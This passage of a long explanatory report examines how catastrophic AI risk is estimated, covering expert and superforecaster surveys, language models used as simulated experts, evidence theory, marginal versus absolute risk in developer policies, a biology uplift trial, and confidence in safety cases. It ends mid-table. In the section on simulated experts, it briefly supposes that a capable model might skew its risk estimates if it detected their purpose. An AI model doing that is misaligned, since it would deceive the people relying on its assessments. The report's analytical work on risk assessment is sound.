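The generalists gave similar answers. Going by the medians, the safeguards and screening remove about nine-tenths of the risk that this AI ability adds. But this is the combined effect of companies keeping their models' weights private and protecting the models against jailbreaks, and of major economies requiring firms that sell synthetic DNA and similar material to check their customers and orders. A single developer controls only some of these measures. The experts assumed that the measures were in place and did not examine any real safeguard, so the 0.4% is weak evidence about whether a particular company's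 filter is good enough.

The medians don't show how widely the experts disagreed. Nor do the confidence intervals in the institute's charts, which describe how far the median might move with a different sample of experts. In a later survey of 77 people, with almost the same question, the median was again 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. If a regulator had set a limit of 0.1% a year, at least a quarter of the respondents would have put the risk below it and at least a quarter above.

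### How the forecasts turned out

Most participants in the 2025 study thought AI would not match the best virologists on the troubleshooting test until after 2030. The institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025, had already done so.

The experts' estimate of today's risk may differ from 1.5%. Someone who expected this score in the 2030s may have imagined it arriving with other abilities, such as skill at guiding people through laboratory work, and might have given a lower estimate for the score without them.

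The later survey found an error in the opposite direction. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict what share of novices would complete all three core tasks in a trial of laboratory work with and without AI.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
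| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters' estimates were the most accurate and the virologists' the least, though the groups were small and the differences could be due to chance. Virologists may underestimate how hard the work is for a beginner. Forecasters underestimated how soon AI would do well on a written test about lab work and overestimated how much it would help a novice in the laboratory, so raising or lowering every estimate would not have corrected both errors.

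Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, now knowing the result. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Such a small change after such a large surprise may be reasonable, because the question also covered laboratory accidents and attacks by skilled people, and a trial with novices provides little evidence about either.

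Parry and colleagues also came close to following Cooke's recommendation by scoring everyone on 12 questions with known answers and looking separately at the best 15 forecasters. Before learning the result, this group gave a median estimate of 0.18% for the outbreak risk, and the middle half of its estimates ran from 0.01% to 0.725%. Selecting the best scorers narrowed the range from 200-fold to about 70-fold.

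The whole group's answers were much closer together in the second survey, perhaps partly because the trial gave the forecasters real evidence. But they had also seen one another's predictions, and moving towards the group's view makes forecasts more alike, not necessarily more accurate.

### Language models as simulated experts

Language models can produce in hours the estimates that take a human panel months. Researchers usually give several copies of a model different profiles, such as a malware analyst or a network defender, and take them through the same steps as human experts. SaferAI needed thousands of estimates for its nine cyberattack scenarios, more than any human panel would have had time to make.

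In the one scenario that people also assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. This is why the two groups could agree on most steps of the attack and still get very different totals. The simulated experts also sometimes estimated that a more capable AI system would help criminals less, although they had been told it could do everything the weaker system could.

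Lorenz and Fritz tested panels of simulated experts on questions with known answers. They hid one AI agent's score on a cybersecurity benchmark and asked a panel to predict it from the other agents' scores. Panels built from GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by about 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the mean of the other scores. When they removed the names of the agents and the benchmark, the predictions became useless on two of the three benchmarks. The panels had relied mostly on prior information about the agents, and they would have less information about a new kind of attack. Their ranges were also too narrow to be trusted as confidence intervals, since they contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

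Simulated experts are easy to question again. When a simulated panel disagreed with the human experts on part of the ransomware study, Lorenz and Fritz read the panel's reasons and found that the question was ambiguous. They reworded it, ran the panel again and got consistent estimates. Reconvening nine busy specialists would have been much harder.

A good record of predicting real events would be more convincing, but *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites studies from 2025 in which superforecasters still outperformed the best models. Newer models may have closed the gap. Even so, skill at forecasting events with known outcomes would not establish how well a model can estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

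Agreement between language models is particularly easy to overrate. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. The median answer was 10%, and 90% of the models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. When 1,321 AI researchers answered the same question, the median was 5%, and 90% of the researchers answered between 0% and 70%.

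As Kauk points out, the models' answers are not independent judgements. The models learned from much of the same text, including published surveys of experts, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, all 241 models together would provide about as much information as two independent ones.

Jackson and colleagues also worry about circularity, because the models making the estimates are the same kind of system as those being assessed. A capable model might skew its answers if it detected what they were for. Policymakers may also be less willing to accept a risk estimate from a machine than from a named person, even if the machine has the better record. For now, simulated experts are most useful for finding badly worded questions and providing rough values that people then check.

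### The argument against existential-risk probabilities

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They argue that a forecaster has no good way to justify any particular figure to a sceptic.

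Most risk estimates are inductive, meaning they rely on past cases. An insurer predicts a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers. Human extinction caused by AI has no similar cases. People have compared it to the extinction of animal species and to the Industrial Revolution, but neither is evidence about whether engineers can build a superintelligent AI or would lose control of it.

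A deductive estimate follows from a theory. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact, which nobody has observed, because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand how impact frequency varies with asteroid size. The future of AI depends on technical progress and on what governments do, and no comparable theory covers either.

That leaves subjective estimates, which come from a forecaster's own judgement and vary widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the middle half of AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%, while three-quarters of the superforecasters put it at 1% or less. The participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

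Narayanan and Kapoor argue that track records can't show who is good at judging very small probabilities, even if a good record might otherwise justify trusting a forecaster who gives no reasons. Suppose a forecaster says 1% for events whose true chance is 1 in a million. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, penalizes each forecast by the square of its error, so each of these forecasts adds a penalty of about 0.0001 when the event doesn't happen. A thousand of them add up to about 0.1, the same penalty as a single 32% forecast for an event that doesn't happen. The forecaster could therefore exaggerate rare risks 10,000-fold and still have an excellent record.

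A forecaster might be perfect except that they never give a probability below 1%. By one calculation, detecting this flaw would take about a trillion forecasts with the Brier score and about a hundred million with another common scoring rule.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who worry about AI are more likely to enter the field or take up forecasting. They find the reasons for suspecting underestimates less persuasive, and set them aside because they place the burden of proof on anyone who wants to restrict people's freedom. Someone who thinks developers should have to show that their products are safe could use the same doubts about forecasting to argue for more caution.

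### The probability behind a decision

A common reply is that people who refuse to state a probability still act on one. Suppose releasing a model would bring $1 billion in benefits and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. A company that weighs expected benefits against expected costs should release the model only if the chance of causing the catastrophe is below 1 in 1,000. If it releases the model, it is acting as though the chance is that low. Stating the probability at least lets other people challenge it.

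Narayanan and Kapoor say in their essay that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk. A reader asks in the comments how anyone could be confident of that if the risk is so hard to estimate.

People cannot avoid making a judgement, as the reply says, but that isn't evidence for the judgement they make. The company's decision is consistent with a probability of 1 in 2,000 or 1 in a billion, and acting on either figure doesn't make it more credible. Some people also decide without weighing outcomes by their probability. For example, a regulator who forbids anything that could conceivably cause a catastrophe is not acting on any particular probability.

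Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments owe people good reasons for burdensome restrictions, and that an unsupported probability isn't a good reason, though they don't object in principle to giving probabilities to unique events. They prefer policies that are worthwhile across a wide range of estimates, even if the risk turns out to be negligible.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is much weaker when applied to narrower questions about safeguards. A developer can use thousands of past cases to estimate how often a filter misses a known kind of request. Laboratory trials produce results within months, so forecasters can build a track record, and blockchain analysts can count ransom payments. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones for this reason, though they warn that benchmark scores may be weak evidence of real-world effects.

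The annual risk of a major epidemic is closer to the cases they criticise, because even ten years without one would provide little evidence about whether 0.3% or 0.03% is more accurate. A judgement about whether measures against catastrophic misuse are adequate may use many inputs that can be checked against experience, but the final probability still depends on some that can't.

Narayanan and Kapoor limit their argument to public policy and say that forecasts may help private companies. But if a developer gives a regulator its experts' best guesses as proof that its safeguards are sufficient, the regulator can fairly ask what supports those guesses.

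### Belief and plausibility

Experts could also report how much they don't know. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) recommends doing this with evidence theory, a branch of mathematics that keeps ignorance separate from chance. Lohn explains it with a six-sided die of which someone has seen only three faces, one with a star and two blank.

If a six-sided die has one face with a star, two blank faces and three hidden faces, the evidence supports a star on the next roll to degree 1/6, because only one face definitely has a star. The probability of a star is 1/3 if the hidden faces are like the visible ones. The plausibility of a star is 4/6, because only two faces are definitely blank.

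In evidence theory, the 1/6 is the belief in a star, meaning the strength of the evidence for it. The 4/6 is the plausibility, meaning what is left of 1 after subtracting the evidence against a star. The gap of 3/6 is ignorance, and it disappears if someone looks at the hidden faces. The 1/3 depends on an extra assumption. Someone who instead assumed that each hidden face was equally likely to be a star or a blank would say 2.5/6, or about 42%.

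Lohn writes an expert's view as three numbers that add up to one: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C and plausibility is C + I. If the unknown part resembles the known part, the probability is C/(C + N), so very different states of knowledge can produce the same figure.

| Evidence for (C) | Evidence against (N) | Ignorance (I) | Probability | Plausibility |
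|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 25% | 25% |
| 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 25% | 99.7% |

Both experts in this table would say "25%" if asked for a probability. The first has a complete picture and thinks a catastrophe is fairly unlikely. The second has almost no evidence either way.

People can also disagree less than their probabilities suggest. In one study, a group of sceptics put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.1% and a group of concerned people put it at 25%. Lohn shows that both groups could have the same belief in catastrophe, 0.0005, if the sceptics had strong evidence against it and the concerned group had hardly any. The groups' stated reasons suggest their beliefs did differ, but the probabilities alone don't show this.

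Lohn advises people to keep asking for probabilities, but also to ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. The same questions would be useful for a safeguard. An evaluator might give a filter that has stopped 50 out of 100 expert attacks a 50% chance of stopping the next one, and give an untested filter the same chance. Asking the two extra questions would show that only the first estimate is based on test results.

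### Combining conflicting evidence

Evidence theory is difficult to apply when experts disagree. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. An analyst must first decide what the remaining 85% and 80% mean. If they represent ignorance, neither expert has given evidence against a catastrophe, and the combined belief in one is 1 − 0.85 × 0.8, or 0.32.

If two experts assign 0.15 and 0.2 to a catastrophe, and the remaining 0.85 and 0.8 are evidence against it, the experts partly contradict each other. Multiplying their numbers gives 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 for agreement that a catastrophe will happen, and 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68 for agreement that it won't. The remaining 0.29 is conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up the rest, so belief in a catastrophe becomes 0.03/0.71, or about 0.042. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance.

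| Meaning of the remainder | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
| Evidence against | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Evidence against | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Evidence against, but each expert only 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Evidence against, but each expert only 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |

The same two statements therefore support a belief anywhere from 0.03 to 0.32, depending on the analyst's choices. Asking the experts directly about their ignorance would remove some of these choices, but the analyst would still have to choose the rule.

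Both rules also assume the experts bring independent evidence. If they have read the same articles, combining their views this way counts the articles twice. For such cases, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which works more like an average. The two experts with 30% reliability have separate beliefs of 0.045 and 0.06, which logarithmic pooling combines to 0.052 and Dempster's rule to 0.078.

Dempster's rule can also give absurd results when experts disagree sharply. The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh described two doctors who examine the same patient. One is 99% certain of meningitis and the other is 99% certain of concussion, and each gives a 1% chance to a brain tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis that both allow, so applying the rule eliminates the other two and makes the tumour certain.

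Yager's rule avoids this by treating nearly all of the doctors' evidence as ignorance, but its result can depend on the order in which the analyst combines the experts' opinions. Suppose two experts are certain that there will be a catastrophe and a third is certain that there won't. If the analyst starts with two who disagree, the result is complete ignorance, and adding the remaining expert changes it to certainty of a catastrophe. If the analyst starts with the two who agree, adding the third produces complete ignorance.

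Lohn acknowledges that these strange and varied outcomes are an important shortcoming, and that belief and plausibility are as hard to elicit accurately as probability. People may find it easier to judge how reliable a source is than whether its claim is true, which would favour belief and plausibility, but analysts have had much more practice with probabilities. Comparing the accuracy of these measures for AI catastrophes would require a record of such catastrophes.

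## Judging risk by comparison

Experts who disagree a hundredfold about the chance of a catastrophe may still agree that a new AI model makes one 1.5 times as likely. A developer can sometimes measure what changes when people get access to a model, even if it can't measure the existing risk.

The starting level of risk can be very uncertain. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) writes that the figures Anthropic used in August 2026 for an attack with a novel biological weapon run from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, a 400-fold range. Part of this range comes from a tenfold uncertainty about whether any given group would try, which a comparison can sometimes leave out.

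### Why shared factors cancel

Suppose each successful cyberattack of some kind does $1 million of damage. An attempt succeeds 2% of the time without a certain AI model and 3% of the time with it. Nobody knows how many attempts criminals make, except that the number, N, is between 10 and 1,000 a year. Expected damage is attempts times success rate times harm, so the damage with the model divided by the damage without it is

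(N × 0.03 × $1 million) / (N × 0.02 × $1 million) = 1.5.

The number of attempts and the harm per success are the same above and below the line, so they cancel.

| Attempts per year | Damage without the model | Damage with the model | Increase | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $0.2 million | $0.3 million | $0.1 million | 1.5 |
| 100 | $2 million | $3 million | $1 million | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | $20 million | $30 million | $10 million | 1.5 |

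The level of damage is uncertain by a factor of 100, but the ratio is 1.5 in every row. The increase, which is the model's marginal risk, is as uncertain as the level because subtracting one figure from the other doesn't cancel the uncertainty. A developer who knows only the ratio can't tell whether the model adds $100,000 of damage a year or $10 million.

Errors shared by two estimates also cancel in their ratio. If an estimator puts both success rates at five times their true values, the ratio is still right. A ratio is also easier to check than an absolute level of risk. Murray and colleagues point out that if a risk model predicts ten times the baseline damage and the yearly figures for real harm don't change, the modellers know that something needs review.

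But a factor cancels only if it is the same on both sides. If the AI model makes attacks look easier and twice as many criminals try, the true ratio is 3, but someone who tested only success rates would still report 1.5. This could easily happen, since in some of SaferAI's cybercrime scenarios AI did most of its damage by increasing the number of attacks.

### Choosing a baseline

The broadest comparison is with a world without AI. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) comes close to this with its High threshold in biology, which compares a model's help to novices with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. For its threshold on novel weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) suggests comparing with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

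Using a fixed date like this as the baseline captures everything later AI has added, but doesn't show how much any one company's model contributes. It is also hard to apply to real cases. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026), for example, looks for uplift in the speed, scale and depth of attacks. Investigators can examine what an attacker did with AI, but they have to guess what the same person would have done without it.

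A developer can instead compare its model with the tools people have now, such as search engines, textbooks and instructional videos. This is closer to the choice an attacker faces. But if today's tools include good AI models, the comparison leaves out any uplift those models already provide. A new model could give an attacker a lot of uplift over the tools of 2021 and almost none over last month's.

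The easiest comparison is usually between a model and its predecessor, because the developer can rerun the same tests. Anthropic uses this kind of comparison between its regular risk reports, publishing a new analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has already analysed. This is a good way to notice a large increase in capability. But if the company was wrong to think the old model safe, it will repeat the mistake if it judges the new one safe because it is no worse.

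Comparisons with other developers' models matter because an attacker turned away by one company can go to another. Suppose five companies offer equally capable models, and an attacker has a 5% chance of success without a model and a 10% chance with any one of them. If one company withdraws its model, the attacker uses another, and the chance stays at 10%. Each company can truthfully say that its own marginal risk is zero, although together they have doubled the attacker's chance of success.

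A company that gives an AI system a job can compare the system with the people who used to do it. The amount of work matters as well as the error rate. If a human engineer introduces a serious security flaw once in 1,000 code changes and an AI system does so once in 2,000, the AI is twice as safe per change. But if it makes 50 times as many changes, it introduces 25 times as many flaws. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so a single weakness can appear in many places at once.

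### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The trial whose result the virologists and superforecasters overestimated directly measured uplift over existing tools. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

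Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants came to a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions. They worked alone on five tasks that together stand in for the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff gave them objectives but no instructions, and they had to pick the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. The AI models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each came from.

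Hong and colleagues decided in advance that their main result would be the share of people who completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), and the difference was far from statistically significant.

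"No significant difference" means that results like these would be unsurprising if AI made no difference, but they would also be unsurprising if AI helped quite a lot. The interval runs from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. It is this wide because only nine people completed the core tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Given how few people succeeded, they calculated that the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

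The other results suggest a modest benefit. More people succeeded with AI than without it on four of the five tasks. In cell culture, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%. That difference was significant, though it was one of several that Hong and colleagues tested. They also broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

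Hong and colleagues fitted one statistical model to all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than one planned in advance. Still, it is fairly good evidence that these models did not give novices like these a fivefold or tenfold advantage.

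A ratio of 1.42 doesn't worry Mowshowitz much. He would worry about a ratio closer to ten, and most of all about people becoming able to do things they previously had no reasonable way to do. Ratios are a poor measure of that last case. If AI raises someone's chance of success from 1 in a million to 1 in 100, the ratio is 10,000, but a trial with 76 people in the control group could not estimate it, because almost certainly none of them would succeed.

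### Why the trial has dated

When the trial began, participants had models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. GPT-5 became available two weeks before the trial ended, and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before. Developers have since replaced all of these models several times. By the time Hong and colleagues published their estimate in February 2026, six months after the last session, the models it described were no longer the best.

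Users will also change. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. More practised users might get more from the same models, although participants who used AI more during the trial did no better at cell culture.

It is also becoming harder to keep a control group from using AI. Hong and colleagues had to block AI tools, including the AI summaries in search engines, and four people in the internet group still reported occasionally using AI to study. The trial also did not cover obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

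### Driverless cars and human drivers

Comparison gives much more usable figures for driverless cars, because they and human drivers both have long records of crashes per mile. In a 2025 paper on Waymo's first 56.7 million driverless miles, Kristofer Kusano and other company researchers found 85% fewer crashes involving suspected serious injury or death than they would expect from human drivers. The 95% interval ran from 39% to 99%, so even the lower end was a large improvement. Waymo reports that by 2026 its cars had avoided 841 injuries over 271 million miles, or about three per million miles.

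Nobody can observe an avoided injury, so any estimate of the injuries Waymo's cars avoid depends on the estimate for human drivers. Suppose the cars had 210 injuries over a distance in which human drivers were expected to have 1,050. If the human estimate is 20% too high, the correct figure is 875, and the cars still have only about a quarter as many. But if the cars had 945 injuries, an apparent improvement of 10%, the same correction would mean they had more injuries than human drivers.

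Researchers estimating the human crash rate need data from the kinds of street where the robotaxis drive, and they have to allow for the many minor crashes that people never report. The human average includes drivers who are drunk, tired or in old cars, so the robotaxis' advantage over a sober person in a new car would be smaller. An overall rate can also hide trouble in particular places, as Waymo's problems in freeway construction zones showed. The robotaxis' record is still too short to compare death rates.

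### Marginal and absolute risk in company policies

AI companies have no record of catastrophes comparable to crash records, but two of them have written comparisons with competitors into their policies. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic distinguished "marginal" risk, which its systems add to the risk from other developers' systems, from "absolute" risk, which the whole industry would pose if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's.

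The second figure addresses the problem of the five companies. Each has a marginal risk of zero, but if all five behave alike, the attacker's chance of success rises from 5% to 10%, and the "absolute" figure includes that whole increase. It still isn't the total risk people face, because it assumes other companies have Anthropic's safeguards. If competitors are more careless, the total is higher. Anthropic's July 2026 policy defines "absolute risk" differently, as what remains of each threat after the company's own safeguards.

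Before February 2026, Anthropic had committed to keeping the absolute risk from its models acceptable whatever other developers did. It now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot promise to follow those recommendations unilaterally. If it judges that the industry-wide risk is high and goes ahead partly because its own share of that risk is small, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and how this affected its decision. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the report. These rules have hardly applied so far, because Anthropic has rated the risks as low or very low.

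Under OpenAI's framework, if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own safeguard requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share supporting information. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this provision soon after OpenAI published it.

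The requirement to stay more protective than the competitor doesn't prevent a large drop in protection. If OpenAI's filter stops 99% of dangerous requests and a competitor's stops 50%, OpenAI could go down to 51% and still meet the requirement. The main obstacle would be OpenAI's judgement about overall risk, which it would make with the competitor's model already available. Weakening the filter would add almost no risk if every attacker would switch to that model, but the stronger filter still protects people from any attackers who wouldn't know about it or couldn't get access to it.

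The provision may change. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was revising the framework. But OpenAI was still using it in September to classify Astra.

### How small steps add up

If each of 20 successive releases is 10% riskier than the one before, the total risk rises by a factor of 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7. Anyone who compares each model only with its predecessor will see just a 10% increase each time.

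A trial like Hong and colleagues' would need about 18,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 7.3%. With 77 in each group, the developer would probably miss the rise and could report "no significant difference" for most or all of the 20 releases.

Medical regulators have faced this problem. In the United States, a company can sell many kinds of medical device after showing that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. In 2013, Brent Ardaugh, Stephen Graves and Rita Redberg traced the approval history of a metal hip implant that its maker had recalled in 2010. The implant's chain of equivalence went back through 95 earlier devices over more than five decades.

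A fixed baseline prevents this drift, since a developer that always compares with the tools of 2021 will measure the full 6.7. But the comparison becomes less realistic every year, because researchers have to recreate conditions that no longer exist. Baselines that use competitors' models are the most likely to drift, because each careless release raises everyone else's baseline.

Even a correct ratio isn't enough to determine whether a risk is acceptable. Suppose society's limit for some catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 a year, and the existing risk is already 1 in 100. A model that increases that risk by 1% adds 1 in 10,000, the entire limit. If the existing risk were 1 in a billion, a model could multiply it by 100 and leave it at 1 in 10 million, far below the limit. To tell these cases apart, a regulator needs at least a rough estimate of the existing risk, which the comparison was supposed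 to make unnecessary.

### The case for comparing

Defenders of marginal risk argue that a decision should depend on what it changes. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses and the others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the world could become less safe. The developer that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. On this view, a company that judges itself only by absolute risk may make a sacrifice without making anyone safer.

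The same reasoning sometimes leads to more caution. Anthropic says that if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. With no comparable model elsewhere, it could not argue that the danger would exist anyway.

Defenders also think it is better for companies to be open about such comparisons. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written by an Anthropic employee in a personal capacity, points out that Anthropic had always warned in the policy that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* concludes that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep, but warns that other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

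Comparative standards have good precedents. French railway engineers have long required a new system to be at least as safe overall as the equivalent one already in service. This works when people accept the older system, as most accept human drivers, because a replacement that is no more dangerous leaves them no worse off. A competitor's AI model is a weaker standard because it may be only months old, and perhaps nobody has shown that its risks are acceptable.

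The argument also assumes that competitors will act the same whatever the developer decides. Anthropic defines a marginal risk analysis as one that accounts for risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Yet by Mowshowitz's account, its August report describes several ways in which the company speeds up its competitors. Competitors copy its models' abilities by training on their output, they use Claude in their own development, and Anthropic's successes attract investment to the whole field. If a release brings a competitor's next dangerous model forward by six months, the comparison should attribute those six months of extra risk to the release. Estimating that risk requires predicting how other companies will react, which no laboratory trial can measure.

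## Doubt about the safety argument itself

Tests, risk models, experts and comparisons all produce figures that are reliable only if the reasoning behind them is sound. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) examines this problem for very small risks, using the fear that experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might threaten humanity. A physicist who puts the chance of such a disaster at one in a billion is assuming that the theory, the model and the arithmetic are all good enough, but the chance that at least one is inadequate is probably much larger than one in a billion.

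If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

Suppose a safety argument puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the risk is 1 in 1,000 if it is. The chance of catastrophe with a sound argument adds about one in a billion to the total, and the chance with a flawed one adds one in a million. The argument therefore supports an estimate of about one in a million, a thousand times higher than the one it gave. If a more refined calculation gave one in a trillion, the total would still be about one in a million, because nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

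When an argument puts a risk at one in a billion, doubt about the argument tends to raise the estimate, because almost any other figure is higher. In principle, the risk could also be lower than claimed. For ordinary risks the adjustment hardly matters, and might change 10% to 10.001%.

### How often arguments fail

Ord and colleagues used retractions of scientific papers to estimate roughly how often arguments are flawed. Journals in a large medical database had retracted about 6 papers in every 100,000. A statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Some retractions are for misconduct, but journals also leave many flawed papers in print. This is weak evidence about any particular company's safety argument, though it makes a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw look optimistic.

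An argument can fail in its theory (T), its model (M) or its calculations (C), so the probability that it is sound is

P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C).

In SaferAI's ransomware study, for example, the theory includes the idea that benchmark scores indicate how much an AI system helps criminals. The model is the particular chain of attack steps, and the calculation is the 100,000 random draws.

Even simple calculations go wrong fairly often. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong 1% to 2% of the time, although lives depend on them. Ord and colleagues expected risk analysts to do better, and considered 1 in 1,000 a reasonable estimate of the error rate for a simple calculation. At that rate, an analysis with 100 independent calculations has about a 10% chance of at least one error. Software errors can also go unnoticed for a long time. A bug in a standard Java search routine lasted nine years because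 it caused trouble only with very large lists.

### Carrying doubt through a safety case

To apply the formula to an AI system, a developer needs a figure for P(A), its confidence in the safety argument. Assurance 2.0, a method for building and checking safety cases, offers ways to calculate one. The developer first arranges the case so that each claim follows logically from the claims below it. People then look for reasons to doubt the case and deal with them before assigning probabilities to the lowest claims and working upwards.

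The manifesto that introduced the method, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), contains two rules for doing this. If a claim needs all of its supporting claims to be true, and they are independent, confidence in it is the product of the confidence in each:

c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ.

If they may not be independent, doubt (1 minus confidence) in the claim is at most the sum of the separate doubts:

d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ.

The same logic applies to verbal ratings. The manifesto suggests that a product of 15 to 25 "highs" might come out as "medium".

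Barrett and colleagues applied both rules to a small part of an imaginary safety case. The main claim in that part was that if criminals used an AI system for a new kind of cyberattack, the developer would take the system offline within seven days. This rested on three smaller claims: monitoring would detect the attack within one day, staff would revise the safety case within five more days, and the system would be offline a day after that.

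Each of the three claims had its own evidence and its own side-claim, which is a condition that must hold for the evidence to count. For instance, a successful test of the shutdown procedure counts only if the test resembled a real emergency. A further side-claim, that there would be no delays between the steps, brought the total to seven components.

With illustrative confidences of 60% to 90% in the evidence, the product rule gave about 20% confidence that the system would be offline in time. The doubts added up to more than 1, so the sum of doubts gave no confidence. Barrett and colleagues then calculated how sure the developer would have to be of each component to reach 95% overall. If the confidence p is the same for all seven, the product rule requires p⁷ = 0.95, so p is 99.27%. The sum of doubts requires 99.29%, which is nearly the same because doubts this small hardly overlap.

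A full safety case has many more components. With 100 components, each would need 99.95% confidence for overall confidence to reach 95%. If each had only 99.3%, overall confidence would be about 50%. Few people can tell 99.3% from 99% by judgement, and most of the experts in Colson and Cooke's studies were overconfident. Even 95% overall confidence may be far too low, since a 5% chance of a flaw that leaves a 1 in 1,000 risk adds 1 in 20,000 to the total risk.

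These rules also penalise thoroughness. Each stated claim adds some doubt, so a developer who spells out ten assumptions gets a lower score than one who leaves them unstated.

### Independent lines of argument

An extra claim should raise confidence if it is a separate reason to believe the conclusion. Two physicists might each estimate a risk at one in a billion, using unrelated arguments that each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. Both arguments would then be flawed one time in a million. If the risk is 1 in 1,000 when all the available arguments are flawed, the total risk is about two in a billion with both arguments, compared with one in a million with only one. But if a tenth of the flaws in each argument come from a mistake that both share, the total risk with both is about one in ten million, 50 times as high as it would be without the shared mistake.

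Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, build this idea into the method they created five years earlier. They no longer recommend the product or the sum of doubts for general use, because both largely ignore how an argument's claims are related. An analyst must now choose a rule that fits the relationship. The choice can matter a great deal, as it does for three claims held with 90%, 85% and 80% confidence.

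| How the three claims support their parent | Rule | Confidence in the parent |
|---|---|---|
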